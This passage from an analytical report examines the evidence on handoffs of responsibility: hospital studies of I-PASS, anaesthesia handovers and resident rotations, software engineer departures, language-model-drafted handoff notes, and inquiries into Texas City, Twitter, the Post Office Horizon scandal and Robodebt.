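Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, which makes sense if better handoffs gave doctors a truer picture of their patients. Medication errors, by far the largest group, did not change significantly, although the heparin case would presumably belong in that group. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining them fell from 43 to zero. It is hard to believe that a handoff programme eliminated them, and a change in how reviewers sorted incidents seems at least as likely.

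Structured handoffs took about as long as the ones they replaced. Doctors spent 2.4 minutes per patient on the spoken handoff before the programme and 2.5 minutes after it, and their time with patients did not fall.

### Wider use, and how much confidence it deserves

The same group then took I-PASS to 32 hospitals, including 12 community hospitals, and to residents (doctors still training in their specialty) who treat adults as well as those who treat children. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023) reported that the share of spoken handoffs with all five parts rose from 20% to 66%, and of written ones from 10% to 74%. Serious harm that the residents attributed to a bad handoff fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per resident per year, and minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3.

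These falls of 47% rest on weaker evidence than the earlier, smaller ones. They come from *Mentored Implementation of I-PASS for Better Handoffs and Safer Care* (Landrigan, 2024), in which researchers asked residents each month to estimate how many patients had been harmed because of a problematic handoff, and 58.6% responded. Nobody checked the answers against patients' records. Residents who had just been through a workshop and a poster campaign may well have been slower to blame the handoff when something went wrong. The improvement in communication is more credible because observers watched the handoffs, although they were local senior doctors who had signed up to champion the programme.

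Research outside children's wards has found similar results. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eighteen months after the programme began, eight of the nine items tracked had improved, but readmissions and complications showed no significant difference. However, readmission is an insensitive measure of handoff quality, because patients return to hospital for many reasons and a detail forgotten at a shift change is seldom one of them.

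The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality commissioned an outside review of structured handoffs between clinicians on the same unit, published in January 2025 as part of *Making Healthcare Safer IV*. The reviewers looked for studies that had measured patient outcomes and found 13, along with two earlier reviews. Only four of the 13 studies were randomised trials, and almost all took place in teaching hospitals.

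The reviewers rated their certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as moderate, and their certainty about SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), an older and simpler format, as low. I-PASS would also have been rated low based on study design alone. The reviewers raised its rating one step because the theory behind it is persuasive and similar practices seem to work in fields such as air travel. They also gave credit for how well the studies described their settings and methods.

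The upgrade is debatable, since common practice in other fields is weak evidence of a benefit. AHRQ also reports that two randomised trials of I-PASS, both in intensive care, found no significant effect on patient outcomes. Nearly all the favourable evidence on outcomes comes from the people who developed the programme, and by 2018 Starmer and Landrigan held equity in the I-PASS Institute, a company built around it. The reviewers respond that the trials used insensitive measures, such as length of stay, and that later users may have left out parts of the training. Both points are reasonable, but neither rules out the possibility that the programme works mainly when its developers run it.

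On a fair reading, structured handoffs clearly improve what people tell each other, probably reduce errors somewhat, and take little extra time. A company deciding whether to use one for its AI systems doesn't need much more evidence than that, because the downside is small.

### Changing anaesthetists during an operation

Studies of I-PASS test whether a better handoff helps. Researchers in anaesthesia have studied the more basic question of whether changing the person in charge does any harm.

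Philip Jones and colleagues (2018) studied the records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario between April 2009 and March 2015. HealthDay's *Complete handover of anesthesia care may up complications* (2018) reports that one anaesthetist handed the patient over completely to another in 1.9% of the operations. "Complete" means that the first anaesthetist was no longer available afterwards, according to an editorial quoted by MLMIC, an American malpractice insurer. These handovers are therefore more like someone leaving a job than taking a short break.

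Within 30 days, 44% of the patients whose anaesthetist changed had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. Adjusting for differences between the patients and operations reduced the gap to 6.8 percentage points (95% interval 4.5 to 9.1). Jones described this as one additional patient harmed for every 15 handovers (University of Michigan IHPI, 2018). He also said that anaesthetists had always assumed handovers were "care neutral" as long as they passed on enough information (Lawson Health Research Institute, *Handover of anesthesia care associated with adverse patient outcomes*).

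Four years later, the HandiCAP trial produced a different result. Melanie Meersch and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients at 12 German hospitals to either a complete handover between anaesthetists or one anaesthetist throughout. Doctors expected the operations to last at least two hours. Within 30 days, about 30% of the handover group and 33% of the others had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication. The handover group's rate was 2.5 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.8 points lower to 1.9 points higher.

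The trial was large enough to rule out an effect the size of Ontario's, because even the bottom of the Ontario range, 4.5 points, lies well outside the trial's interval. It could still have missed a harm of up to two points, or one patient in 50, which would matter a great deal if it were real.

Confounding is probably the biggest part of the explanation. An operation that goes badly takes longer, and a long operation is more likely to outlast the anaesthetist's shift. The complication then causes the handover, but the record shows only that both occurred. Adjustment can remove the effect of differences that hospitals record, and in Ontario it removed more than half of the raw 15-point gap. Nobody knows how much of the remainder would disappear if the records were more complete. Randomisation deals with this problem because chance decides which operations have a handover, regardless of how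 they go.

The setting may matter too. Handovers were rare in Ontario, though increasing, but they can be routine elsewhere. *Enhancing Physician Satisfaction and Patient Safety Through an Artificial Intelligence–Driven Scheduling System* (2025) cites reported rates of between 2% and 40%. Where handovers are rare, each one is more likely to happen on an unusual day, and staff have less practice at them. Some hospitals staff an operation with a team, so a colleague who knows the patient may stay when the anaesthetist leaves. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* (2019) found no link at a hospital that works this way, and lists differences in care models as one possible reason why studies conflict.

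Studies of patient records conflict on whether handovers are linked to worse outcomes. A review of 138,932 surgical patients at the Cleveland Clinic linked handovers to more deaths and complications. *Anesthesia Care Handovers and Risk of Adverse Outcomes* analysed 140,754 anaesthetics at another large American hospital and found no such link, with an odds ratio of 0.957 for each extra handover (95% interval 0.895 to 1.022), where 1 means no difference. A later study of 102,156 heart operations in Ontario, *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, again found more deaths after handovers. The two American datasets are nearly equal in size but gave different results, which suggests that more records of the same kind won't settle the question.

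The quality of the handovers could also differ. Anaesthetists in a trial know that their handovers are being studied and may take more care. Routine records also cover hurried handovers at the end of a bad shift. If so, both findings could be partly true, because handovers would do little harm unless they were done poorly. Neither team can confirm this, because the Ontario records don't show what the two anaesthetists told each other.

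The randomised trial deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether a change of anaesthetist is harmful in itself. This is mildly good news for organisations that change system owners often. A new person isn't necessarily a danger if they are qualified, the old one briefs them, and the patient is in plain view with every monitor running. Tom was neither qualified nor briefed, and he had only a partial view of the system he took over.

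### Doctors who rotate off the ward

When residents on a hospital ward rotate, the handover is closer to a change of owner than when an anaesthetist takes over one patient for a few hours. Every few weeks, the residents move to another service and leave all their patients to a successor the patients have usually never met. The old doctor doesn't come back the next morning, though the successor could track them down elsewhere in the hospital.

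In *Association Between End-of-Rotation Resident Transition in Care and Mortality Among Hospitalized Patients* (2016), Joshua Denson and colleagues used records of 230,701 discharges from ten US veterans' hospitals between 2008 and 2014. They compared patients who were in hospital when their doctors changed rotation with patients who were not. Interns are doctors in their first year of training, and the more senior residents supervise them.

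| Who rotated off | Died in hospital, patients with a changeover | Died in hospital, other patients | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern only | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.12 (1.03 to 1.21) |
| Senior resident only | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.07 (0.99 to 1.16) |
| Both | 4.0% | 2.1% | 1.18 (1.06 to 1.33) |

Length of stay distorts the raw percentages. Patients who stay three weeks are almost certain to be there for a changeover that most two-day patients miss, and long-staying patients are sicker to begin with. Adjustment shrinks the near doubling of deaths to a 7% to 18% increase in the odds of death, and it may not have gone far enough. In a stricter comparison, Denson's team found no significant difference in mortality between patients admitted just before a changeover and patients admitted on the same days two weeks later.

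So this study doesn't establish that rotation causes deaths, but it hints at what might make rotation safer. Patients who lost both doctors at once had the highest odds ratio, as one would expect if a doctor who stayed kept the context, though the intervals overlap too much to be sure. Still, staggering two departures takes an organisation little effort. If the insurer has a system owner and a deputy who both know why the flood exclusion exists, it would be unwise to promote both out of those roles in the same month.

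The hospitals in this study already had some sort of handoff at each rotation, so the results can't show what happens without one, which was closer to Tom's experience.

### Engineers who leave

Software is also closer to the insurer's problem in that a program keeps running after its author leaves, and if nobody remembers the reason for a decision, the consequences can take months to appear.

Nachiappan Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, looked for predictors of which parts of Microsoft's Windows Vista would fail after release. For each of more than 3,400 binaries, the compiled files that make up the system, they calculated eight measures of the organisation behind it. One was the number of engineers who had worked on the file and since left the company. Others included how many people had worked on the file,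 how far up the hierarchy the first manager responsible for most of the work was, and how many groups had contributed.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to two thirds of the files and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with different random splits. They did the same with models based on more conventional predictors. Precision is the share of flagged files that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone files that the model flagged.

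| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational measures | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between files | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests covered | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Knowing who had worked on a file, and how they were organised, predicted failures better than knowing about the code itself. This doesn't prove that departures cause defects, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Only one of the eight measures concerned former engineers, and the table gives the performance of all eight together. Departures and defects could also occur together for other reasons. An old, tangled component accumulates former engineers simply because it is old, and engineers may leave because a component is unpleasant to work on.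 The study also covers only one product from one company.

Audris Mockus (2010) tested departures more directly in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software Defects*. In one large software project, he found that customers were more likely to report a defect in a piece of code when the organisation around it had changed. Recent departures in particular were associated with a higher probability of defects, after he allowed for features of the code and of the developers. The focus on recent departures makes this somewhat better evidence than a count of everyone who has ever left. But a project in trouble can produce both resignations and defects, and it is hard to tell from one project's records whether the resignations caused the defects.

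Neither study recorded whether or how the engineers who left had handed over their work. The results average over careful and sudden departures, so they can't show how much harm a good handoff would prevent. But they do suggest that a company without time to review all its automated systems could reasonably start with those whose builders have mostly left.

### Handoff notes that a language model writes

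If busy people leave things out of handover notes, a language model could read the whole record and write the note for them. Hospitals have started to test this. In an early evaluation, Vince Hartman and colleagues (2024) had a model draft notes for patients moving from an emergency department to a ward. Clinicians rated the model's notes a little below the doctors' own. On a 5-point scale, the model's notes scored 4.04 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for the doctors' notes.

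Christopher Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, compared summaries written by doctors and by a large language model to tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. Reviewers assessed both versions for 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which, and rated their overall quality about the same. The model's summaries were more concise and easier to follow, but less complete. They also contained more errors, with an average of 2.9 omissions, inaccuracies and inventions per summary, against 1.8 in the doctors' versions.

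Models have improved a great deal since then, so the models' error rates are probably out of date. The doctors' figure is still useful, because people who complain about mistakes in a machine's notes tend to compare them with perfect human notes, when notes written by people also contain mistakes.

Even a better model can only summarise what somebody recorded, so it would miss a reason that Ruth gave only aloud. If the log showed an exclusion and a storm in the same week, the model might also supply a plausible reason for the exclusion, as the night doctor did for the heparin, and state it as confidently as everything else. That would be worse than a gap, because Tom would be less likely to ask.

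Models might be more useful for preparing a handoff than for writing the finished note. A model could list every setting that differs from the default and has no recorded reason, and Ruth could spend her last week explaining those settings. The hospital studies didn't test this use.

### Authority that comes with the job

The definition of a handoff that AHRQ quotes includes the transfer of authority and responsibility as well as information. But the five parts of I-PASS all concern information, and so does nearly everything researchers measured about the handoffs themselves. This is sensible in a hospital, because a doctor who comes on duty can already prescribe drugs, order scans and stop a treatment. The hospital attached those powers to the post long before, so the replacement anaesthetist controls the patient's drugs from the first minute.

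As a result, the hospital studies include nobody like Tom, who is responsible for a system he can't pause. The software studies may include some people like him, such as an engineer who inherited a component without permission to change it, but the records don't identify them. A handoff could get full marks on all five parts of I-PASS without giving the new owner a working account.

The hospital evidence supports asking Ruth for an action list and contingency plans, and asking Tom to summarize them while she is still there to correct him. It doesn't show how often new owners lack the power to intervene, or how much harm results. In an afternoon, a company could find out how many of its own new owners lack that power by asking everyone who took over a system in the past year to pause a test copy of it with their own account, and counting how many can.

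## Inquiries into accidents and failures after a change of owner

Hospital records show that one anaesthetist replaced another, but not what the first told the second. Official investigators can often find out what people told their successors, because they can demand documents and question people under oath. They have done so after failures at a Texas refinery, at Twitter, at the British Post Office and in Australia's welfare system. At the refinery, knowledge was lost between two shifts. In Australia, officials had the knowledge, but the welfare scheme went ahead anyway. The Twitter and Post Office cases fall between these two.

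### Texas City: a shift change during a start-up

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that processes petrol components. A distillation tower flooded with liquid, the pressure rose too high, and hydrocarbons shot out of a vent stack and ignited. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, the explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. Many of the victims were in or around work trailers near the stack.

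The start-up spanned a shift change. Brazier (2007), a consultant who summarised the investigation's findings, notes that the night operator left early. The handover was brief because the operator who had done the work took no part in it. The shift log might have supplied the missing information, but its entries were short and ambiguous.

The day operator at the control board took over a tower that someone else had begun to fill. BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* concluded that he overfilled and overheated it without understanding that this would raise the pressure. He presumably had the authority he needed, since he was working the controls and could have cut the flow, but he did not know the tower's true condition.

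A second handoff failed at supervisor level. One supervisor left the site because of a family emergency, and Brazier reports that nobody was assigned to provide effective cover. The company's investigators found that supervisors were absent during the shift change and at key stages of the start-up, and that it was unclear who was supervising it. This was worse than a name-only handoff, because nobody took over the supervisor's responsibility. An acceptance rule would have exposed the problem immediately, since somebody would have had to say "I have it" before he left.

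The site had good reason to increase supervision that day. Amoco, the oil company that had merged with BP, had earlier analysed 15 incidents and found that such incidents were ten times more likely during start-up than in normal operation. Site guidelines called for extra help during start-ups, including additional operators at the control board.

Some of what went wrong involved inaccurate records rather than lost information. Human Factors 101's *BP Texas City* recounts that somebody had reported a faulty control valve to a supervisor, who later signed start-up papers stating that all the control valves had been tested and worked. A successor who relied on those papers would have been worse off than one with no papers, who would at least have had a reason to ask about the valves.

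The two investigations also emphasise different causes. BP's report focuses on steps that operators skipped and supervisors did not check. The Board's full report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), names BP's safety culture and the regulators' oversight among its key issues, and traces the disaster to organisational causes well beyond the one unit. BP had an obvious interest in the narrower account. But even on the wider account, the shift change was part of the reason that nobody fully understood the start-up, which was already badly run.

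In 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The disaster killed 167 people.

### Twitter: controls without owners

A refinery at least has an incoming shift. Many of the people who left Twitter in late 2022 had no successor.

The company, now called X Corp., was already supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator. In May 2022 it paid a $150 million penalty over its use of people's contact details and agreed to a stricter order. The order required it to run a privacy and security programme, review new products for risks before launch, and let an outside assessor check the programme. Programmes like this consist of controls, such as a rule about who may open a database, and each control normally has an owner who keeps it working.

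Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), a court filing based largely on sworn testimony from former employees and the assessor, describes the departures that followed. Layoffs on 4 November cut the workforce by about half. Within days the heads of privacy, information security and compliance resigned. They had been the last members of the committee that kept the company's data practices in line with the order. Nearly half of the team responsible for security, governance, risk and compliance also left.

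Damien Kieran, the departed privacy chief, testified that nobody was responsible for about 37% of the controls in the privacy programme. Lea Kissner, who had led information security, said that about half of the controls in the security programme had no designated owner. Both figures are recollections by executives who had resigned and may not have felt kindly towards the company. But the assessor, the accounting firm EY, independently noticed the same gaps in ownership from information that the company supplied in December and January.

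A control can keep working after it loses its owner. A database, for example, still blocks unauthorized users after its administrator has left. But nobody reviews who has access, and nobody is watching for the alert if the control fails, so many of these controls probably became small orphaned systems.

On paper, Musk covered all the gaps, because he had taken personal charge of the privacy and security programme. At a meeting around 10 November, Seth Wilson, who managed the response to security threats, asked who he should now go to about incidents. According to Wilson, Musk called himself "the single person responsible" and told him to "just go straight to me".

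Tom lacks the authority to carry out his responsibility. Musk, as chief executive and sole director, had nearly unlimited authority, so he met the condition that responsibility should not exceed authority. He did not meet the condition that authority should not exceed ability, because no single person can operate every control in a large company or know why each exists. Having a clearly named person in charge still helped Wilson, who knew whom to call, but it didn't replace the missing owners.

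The filing gives several examples. In December, Musk ordered staff to move servers to another data centre. Company policy required servers to be wiped before they left a data centre, but staff had days or weeks for a job that needed months, and the servers went out unwiped. Twitter Blue, a paid verification service, launched without the usual security and privacy review. The company suspended it the next day because people were using it to impersonate others.

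In a third incident, the remaining staff prevented the harm. Musk reportedly told them to give an outside journalist full access to everything at Twitter. Long-serving security employees feared this would expose users' private information in breach of the order, so they had colleagues look things up for the journalist instead. They could do this because they knew what the order required and why. A newcomer who knew only Musk's instruction would have had less reason to hesitate.

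EY's experience is the closest of these to Tom's. Its main contact at the company changed six times in two months, and in one fortnight the company referred EY to three different people. An assessor also needs a letter in which a manager confirms that their account of the programme is true. By February 2023, EY partner David Roque was wondering whether anyone at the company would be in a position to sign one. The company could easily have nominated somebody, but that person would have been vouching for work they hadn't seen. EY resigned that month, and the company hired another assessor.

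The account so far is one side's case. X Corp. told the court that the FTC's investigation had "spiraled out of control and become tainted by bias", as Fortune (2023) reported, and complained of 16 demand letters since the takeover. It wanted the court to end the order and stop the FTC from questioning Musk. The government replied that the FTC had asked so many questions because of the scale and suddenness of the departures. A later report, *Elon Musk tries again to escape FTC audits of X data handling*, suggests that the first attempt didn't free the company from the order. The dispute was mostly about the FTC's conduct and powers, and it doesn't show how much harm users suffered because controls had no owner.

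### The Post Office: an expert witness and four general counsel

The British Post Office runs most of its branches through self-employed subpostmasters. From 1999 their accounts ran on Horizon, a computer system from the Japanese company Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office brought prosecutions over the supposed shortfalls. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that more than 700 branch managers received criminal convictions between 1999 and 2015.

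Many of those cases relied on expert evidence from Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, an outside barrister, advised the Post Office that Jenkins's evidence was "fatally undermined" (quoted in BBC News, 2024). This advice, known as the Clarke Advice, meant that the Post Office could no longer use its expert and that people already convicted might have grounds to appeal. Clarke wrote a second advice about the alleged shredding of documents.

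The advice went to the general counsel, the company's most senior lawyer. Four people held that post, or its equivalent, in the years that matter:

| Lawyer | In charge | What they had heard about Horizon, on the evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Susan Crichton | Head of legal from 2010, responsible for prosecutions from 2012, left in 2013 | Recalls no talk of bugs when she took over prosecutions; received the Clarke Advice on 17 July 2013 |
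| Chris Aujard (interim) | 2013 to early 2015 | Knew of the problem with Jenkins from his second day; says colleagues told him of no defects beyond those already reported |
| Jane MacLeod | January 2015 to May 2019 | Had several weeks of briefings whose content she cannot recall |
| Ben Foat | From May 2019 | Somebody told him Horizon was robust |

Crichton herself had received only a limited handover. Until 2012 the Post Office belonged to Royal Mail, whose lawyers handled its prosecutions. In evidence to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), she recalled visiting two of those lawyers, Rob Wilson and Jarnail Singh, early in 2012. Asked whether there was any formal handover, she said that from memory there was nothing beyond this visit. Singh then moved to the Post Office with his files. He had worked on the case of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster. Crichton thought she had probably discussed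 with him any bugs that case brought up, but she couldn't remember doing so.

The minutes of a board meeting in January 2012 record Crichton as saying that the Post Office had won every prosecution that relied on Horizon. This was false. She thinks she got the claim from Wilson or Singh, and she explained that lawyers with long service "must know what they're talking about". When a successor repeats an assurance to the board, it carries more weight because a second person has given it, even though nobody has checked it again.

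When the Clarke Advice arrived the following year, Crichton had the authority to act on it and did so. The Post Office began to review past prosecutions and look for a new expert. She believes the board heard about this, but she isn't sure anyone told it the reason, that the evidence of the previous expert, Jenkins, had been discredited. She thinks she discussed Jenkins with Paula Vennells, the chief executive, soon after receiving the advice, but she can't remember what she told Vennells.

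Asked why the second advice, on shredding, never reached the board, Crichton said she didn't think there had been "the opportunity". She attended board meetings only by invitation, and at that time there were update calls but no meeting. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, suggested that timing mattered less than having a process that would eventually get the advice to the board. She agreed and accepted that setting one up had been her responsibility. She also said she normally gave directors a summary of legal advice rather than the advice itself, which is sensible with busy directors but lets whoever writes the summary decide how alarming the advice sounds.

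Crichton left that autumn. According to BBC News (2024), she told the inquiry that the company had made her feel like a scapegoat with no choice but to leave. An employee in that position has little time or goodwill for a careful handover, and her employer may not want one from her.

It is not entirely clear what her successor, Aujard, knew. He learned of the problem with Jenkins almost at once, and the closest he came to telling the board was a document that referred to "associated issues". Yet ITV News' *'I'm deeply sorry'* (2024) reports that when the inquiry asked him whether the legal team had told him of bugs in Horizon, he answered "no, the opposite". These can both be true if he understood that one witness had become unusable but not that the software itself was in doubt, although the Clarke Advice also mentions bugs. If that is what happened, he learned the practical consequence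 without the reason it mattered, much as Tom did when he eventually heard about the flood exclusion.

Aujard also lacked the final say over prosecutions. As an interim lawyer, he could advise against a prosecution policy but couldn't easily overrule the chief executive, Vennells. By his account, the management committee wanted to pause all prosecutions in 2013, but she wanted some to continue.

The plan for the next handoff was much better. In *First Witness Statement of Jane Elizabeth MacLeod* (2024), the third general counsel recalls that the Post Office suggested she overlap with Aujard for three months. After four to six weeks, they agreed that he should stop coming in, because having two general counsel confused people. He remained available at home until his contract ended, but she can't recall whether she asked him anything specific.

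Even the shortened overlap was far longer than any in the control rooms, but MacLeod still may not have learned the most important fact from it. She relied on Aujard and the heads of her teams to raise the matters they thought appropriate, and there were many, because the post covered risk, internal audit, security and company administration as well as law. She had worked in financial services and had almost no experience of litigation, which would have made it harder to know what to ask about old prosecutions.

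She did ask for recent papers from the board, which was a good idea, but they would help only if someone had described the problem plainly in them. Nobody probably had, judging by the evidence of her two predecessors. A successor who reads the official record learns only what earlier owners were willing to put there. BBC News (2024) described Crichton's evidence as a picture of an organisation where discussions often went unrecorded.

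The confusion over having two general counsel is a fair objection to long overlaps. A clear acceptance of responsibility by the new owner would answer most of it, since everyone can know that MacLeod is in charge from Monday while Aujard stays nearby to answer questions. Sending the old owner home would also prevent the confusion, but people would be less likely to ask them questions.

Foat followed MacLeod in 2019, nearly six years after the Clarke Advice. By then the subpostmasters were suing the Post Office, and they won in the High Court that year. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *INQ00001199* (2024) records that, during Foat's evidence, counsel recalled that he had said in his witness statement that he had been told Horizon was robust, like an air traffic control system.

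Vennells was chief executive from 2012 to 2019 and stayed through two changes of general counsel, so what she knew in 2013 matters more than what any general counsel told the next. If Crichton gave her the substance of the advice, she still knew it after both changes, but she may never have known the reason if Crichton told her only the outcome. The inquiry has not yet published its findings on this.

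The newest published volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, Volume 1, deals with the human impact of the scandal and with compensation, so everything above about who told whom is still testimony, some of it from people with reputations to protect. Sir Wyn will publish the remaining volumes together, after the people he intends to criticise have received warning letters and had a chance to respond. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), by a journalist who follows the case, attributes the delay largely to these letters. The police are concentrating on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution, but are waiting for the final report before setting out their timetable.

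### Robodebt: legal advice that the next document reversed

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare office with their yearly income from tax records. The tax records didn't show when people had earned the money, so the system divided it evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record shows $13,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $500 each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden $500 a fortnight while on benefits, and is given a debt for money she was entitled to.

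Two departments shared responsibility for the Robodebt scheme. The Department of Human Services ran the payments and developed the proposal, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Department of Social Services looked after policy, and its minister, Scott Morrison, put the scheme forward in the 2015 budget.

The Royal Commission, whose report North Coast Voices quotes, found that before the scheme began, Social Services had advised Human Services that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law, and that Morrison knew of this advice. The proposal that went forward for the budget then took the opposite legal position without explanation. Morrison testified that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice, which the commission rejected as untrue. He has rejected the commission's criticisms of him.

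So the first minister had both the context and the authority to act on it, and could have sought new legislation or dropped the idea. His successors inherited a running scheme and a cabinet decision that appeared to have settled its legality. Anyone who went back to the budget proposal would find the reassuring answer but not the warning it had replaced.

People in the departments kept questioning whether the scheme was legal. Mark Gladman, a former deputy general counsel at Human Services, testified that he had voiced concerns in 2017, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023). Other senior officials said they had also raised the issue, but nothing came of it. Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, called the departmental legal advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get". A new minister who asked whether the lawyers were content could therefore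 have received written confirmation that they were.

By 2019 the responsible minister was Stuart Robert. InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023) reports that he denied dismissing a warning from the head of his department that the scheme was unlawful. He said he took the advice to the prime minister, by then Scott Morrison, within two hours. There had been several changes of minister before the warning reached Morrison, who, the commission found, had known about the original advice more than four years earlier.

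By the time the scheme ended, the government had sent debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people and unlawfully recovered more than $750 million. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in 2019. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later examined the conduct of people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its report (NACC, 2026) covers only specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, including how the scheme gained cabinet approval and the dealings with the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who had opened his own investigation. The commission considered whether anyone's conduct met the legal definition of serious corruption, a narrower question than whether officials passed on what they knew.

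The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that when legal advice has been given on whether a proposal needs new legislation, the proposal should state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal service, has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. It also recommended that the standard wording of proposals make clear who is advising on which risk, and that departments record the basis for the assumptions behind schemes like Robodebt. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

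These rules concern budget proposals, but they would also help a new minister, who could see whose advice the scheme relies on and call that person. The rules help mainly because they bring in a lawyer from outside the department that wants the scheme.

### Knowledge that got lost and knowledge that people kept back

A missing fact looks the same to the successor whether the predecessor forgot it or hid it. The remedies differ a good deal, though, so it matters which of the two happened:

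| What the next person lacked | Who had it | Why it didn't arrive | Would a better handoff form have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true state of the tower at Texas City | The night operator, at least in part | He left early and the log was thin | Probably |
| How and why to run certain controls at Twitter | Staff who had left | They went within days, often with nobody to replace them | Little, without more time and a successor |
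| The reason the Post Office dropped its expert | Its lawyers | Disputed: no process, poor memory, or a wish to soften it | Only if the writer was willing to be blunt |
| That income averaging needed a new law | Officials and a minister | The budget proposal reversed the advice without explanation | Hardly |

A structured handoff works when the outgoing owner wants to inform the successor but might forget something. The form prompts the owner's memory, and the successor can ask about anything it misses. Someone who wants to hide a fact can fill in every box and still leave it out. The supervisor at Texas City had a form and still signed for valves that had not been tested.

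The Post Office case suggests a middle category that may be more common than either. A board can hear of "associated issues" when the underlying message was that the company's expert could not be trusted, without anyone having lied. Each person shortens the message for the next and drops the alarming part, perhaps out of tact or because they assume others know it. After two or three changes of owner, the reason for concern is lost, though everyone can truthfully say they mentioned the subject. Passing on the original document with the summary is an easy way to guard against this. If Aujard's successor had received the Clarke Advice itself in her first week, she would not have had to rely on anyone's summary of it.

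If an outgoing owner deliberately withholds information, the new owner needs sources that the outgoing owner does not control. Suppose Ruth had known that one of her own settings caused the double payments. She could easily have written "vendor fault" on a handover form. Tom would learn more from the system's change log, if Ruth can't edit it, and from half an hour with the vendor's engineer without her present. The new owner of an important system could also have a standing right to speak to its outside lawyers and auditors, and to staff two levels down. At the Department of Human Services, an incoming minister might have learned more from talking to the deputy general counsel than from reading the official file.

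Handover forms can deter some dishonesty. A signed answer to a specific question makes a lie easier to prove later, and some people who would stay silent will not sign a false statement. But this deters only people who expect somebody to check, and it doesn't help when the successor would also prefer not to know. Robodebt's later ministers and officials received many warnings, and several of the people who warned them thought nobody had acted.

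### Hindsight and the ordinary handovers nobody investigates

Everybody who reads an inquiry already knows the outcome, which changes how they see the earlier events. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told the outcome judged it more likely, given the facts, than those who weren't, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

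Crichton's testimony shows hindsight bias. Counsel asked whether she had thought at the time that the claim about winning every Horizon case was very strongly worded. She replied that she should have been more suspicious. Counsel said this was probably hindsight and asked whether the thought had crossed her mind then, and she said she didn't think so. The second answer is more useful for designing a handoff because it is evidence of how the claim looked in 2012, while the first is about what a wiser person might have done.

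Hindsight also makes the missing item look easy to pick out. While the Post Office was recruiting MacLeod in 2014, it briefed her on mail, government services, telecoms and financial services, and the dispute with subpostmasters came up without special emphasis. We now know that the dispute mattered, but a handover that gave equal space to everything somebody might later regret omitting would have run to hundreds of pages, and she wouldn't have had time to read it.

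MacLeod was also relying on her memory of events from up to nine years earlier. She had kept no documents, and the inquiry gave her 272, totalling about 3,500 pages. These were presumably chosen because they seemed important afterwards, so they could refresh her memory of the scandal far better than of an ordinary week.

The other weakness is that inquiries cover only failures. Suppose that 60% of shift changes at a refinery leave a thin log, and that two accidents both follow thin logs. Even if thin logs had nothing to do with accidents, this would happen 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). To learn whether thin logs are dangerous, somebody would also have to read the logs from uneventful shifts, and people investigating one explosion have little reason to do so.

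Amoco's figure, that start-ups carry ten times the risk of normal operation, is the only one in these four cases that measures how much a condition raises the danger. It rests on only 15 incidents, though, and concerns start-ups, not changes of shift. The 37% at Twitter has no such comparison. Kieran, who was well placed to know, blamed the layoffs for the gap, but a count of ownerless controls from before October 2022 would show how much of it was new.

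Inquiries also never cover the cases where a successor asked an awkward question in the first week and stopped something harmful, because nobody appoints a judge to investigate a scheme that a new minister quietly cancelled. Newcomers catch some errors at mission control, and some new general counsel and ministers presumably do the same, so a collection of scandals will make changes of owner look more dangerous than they are.

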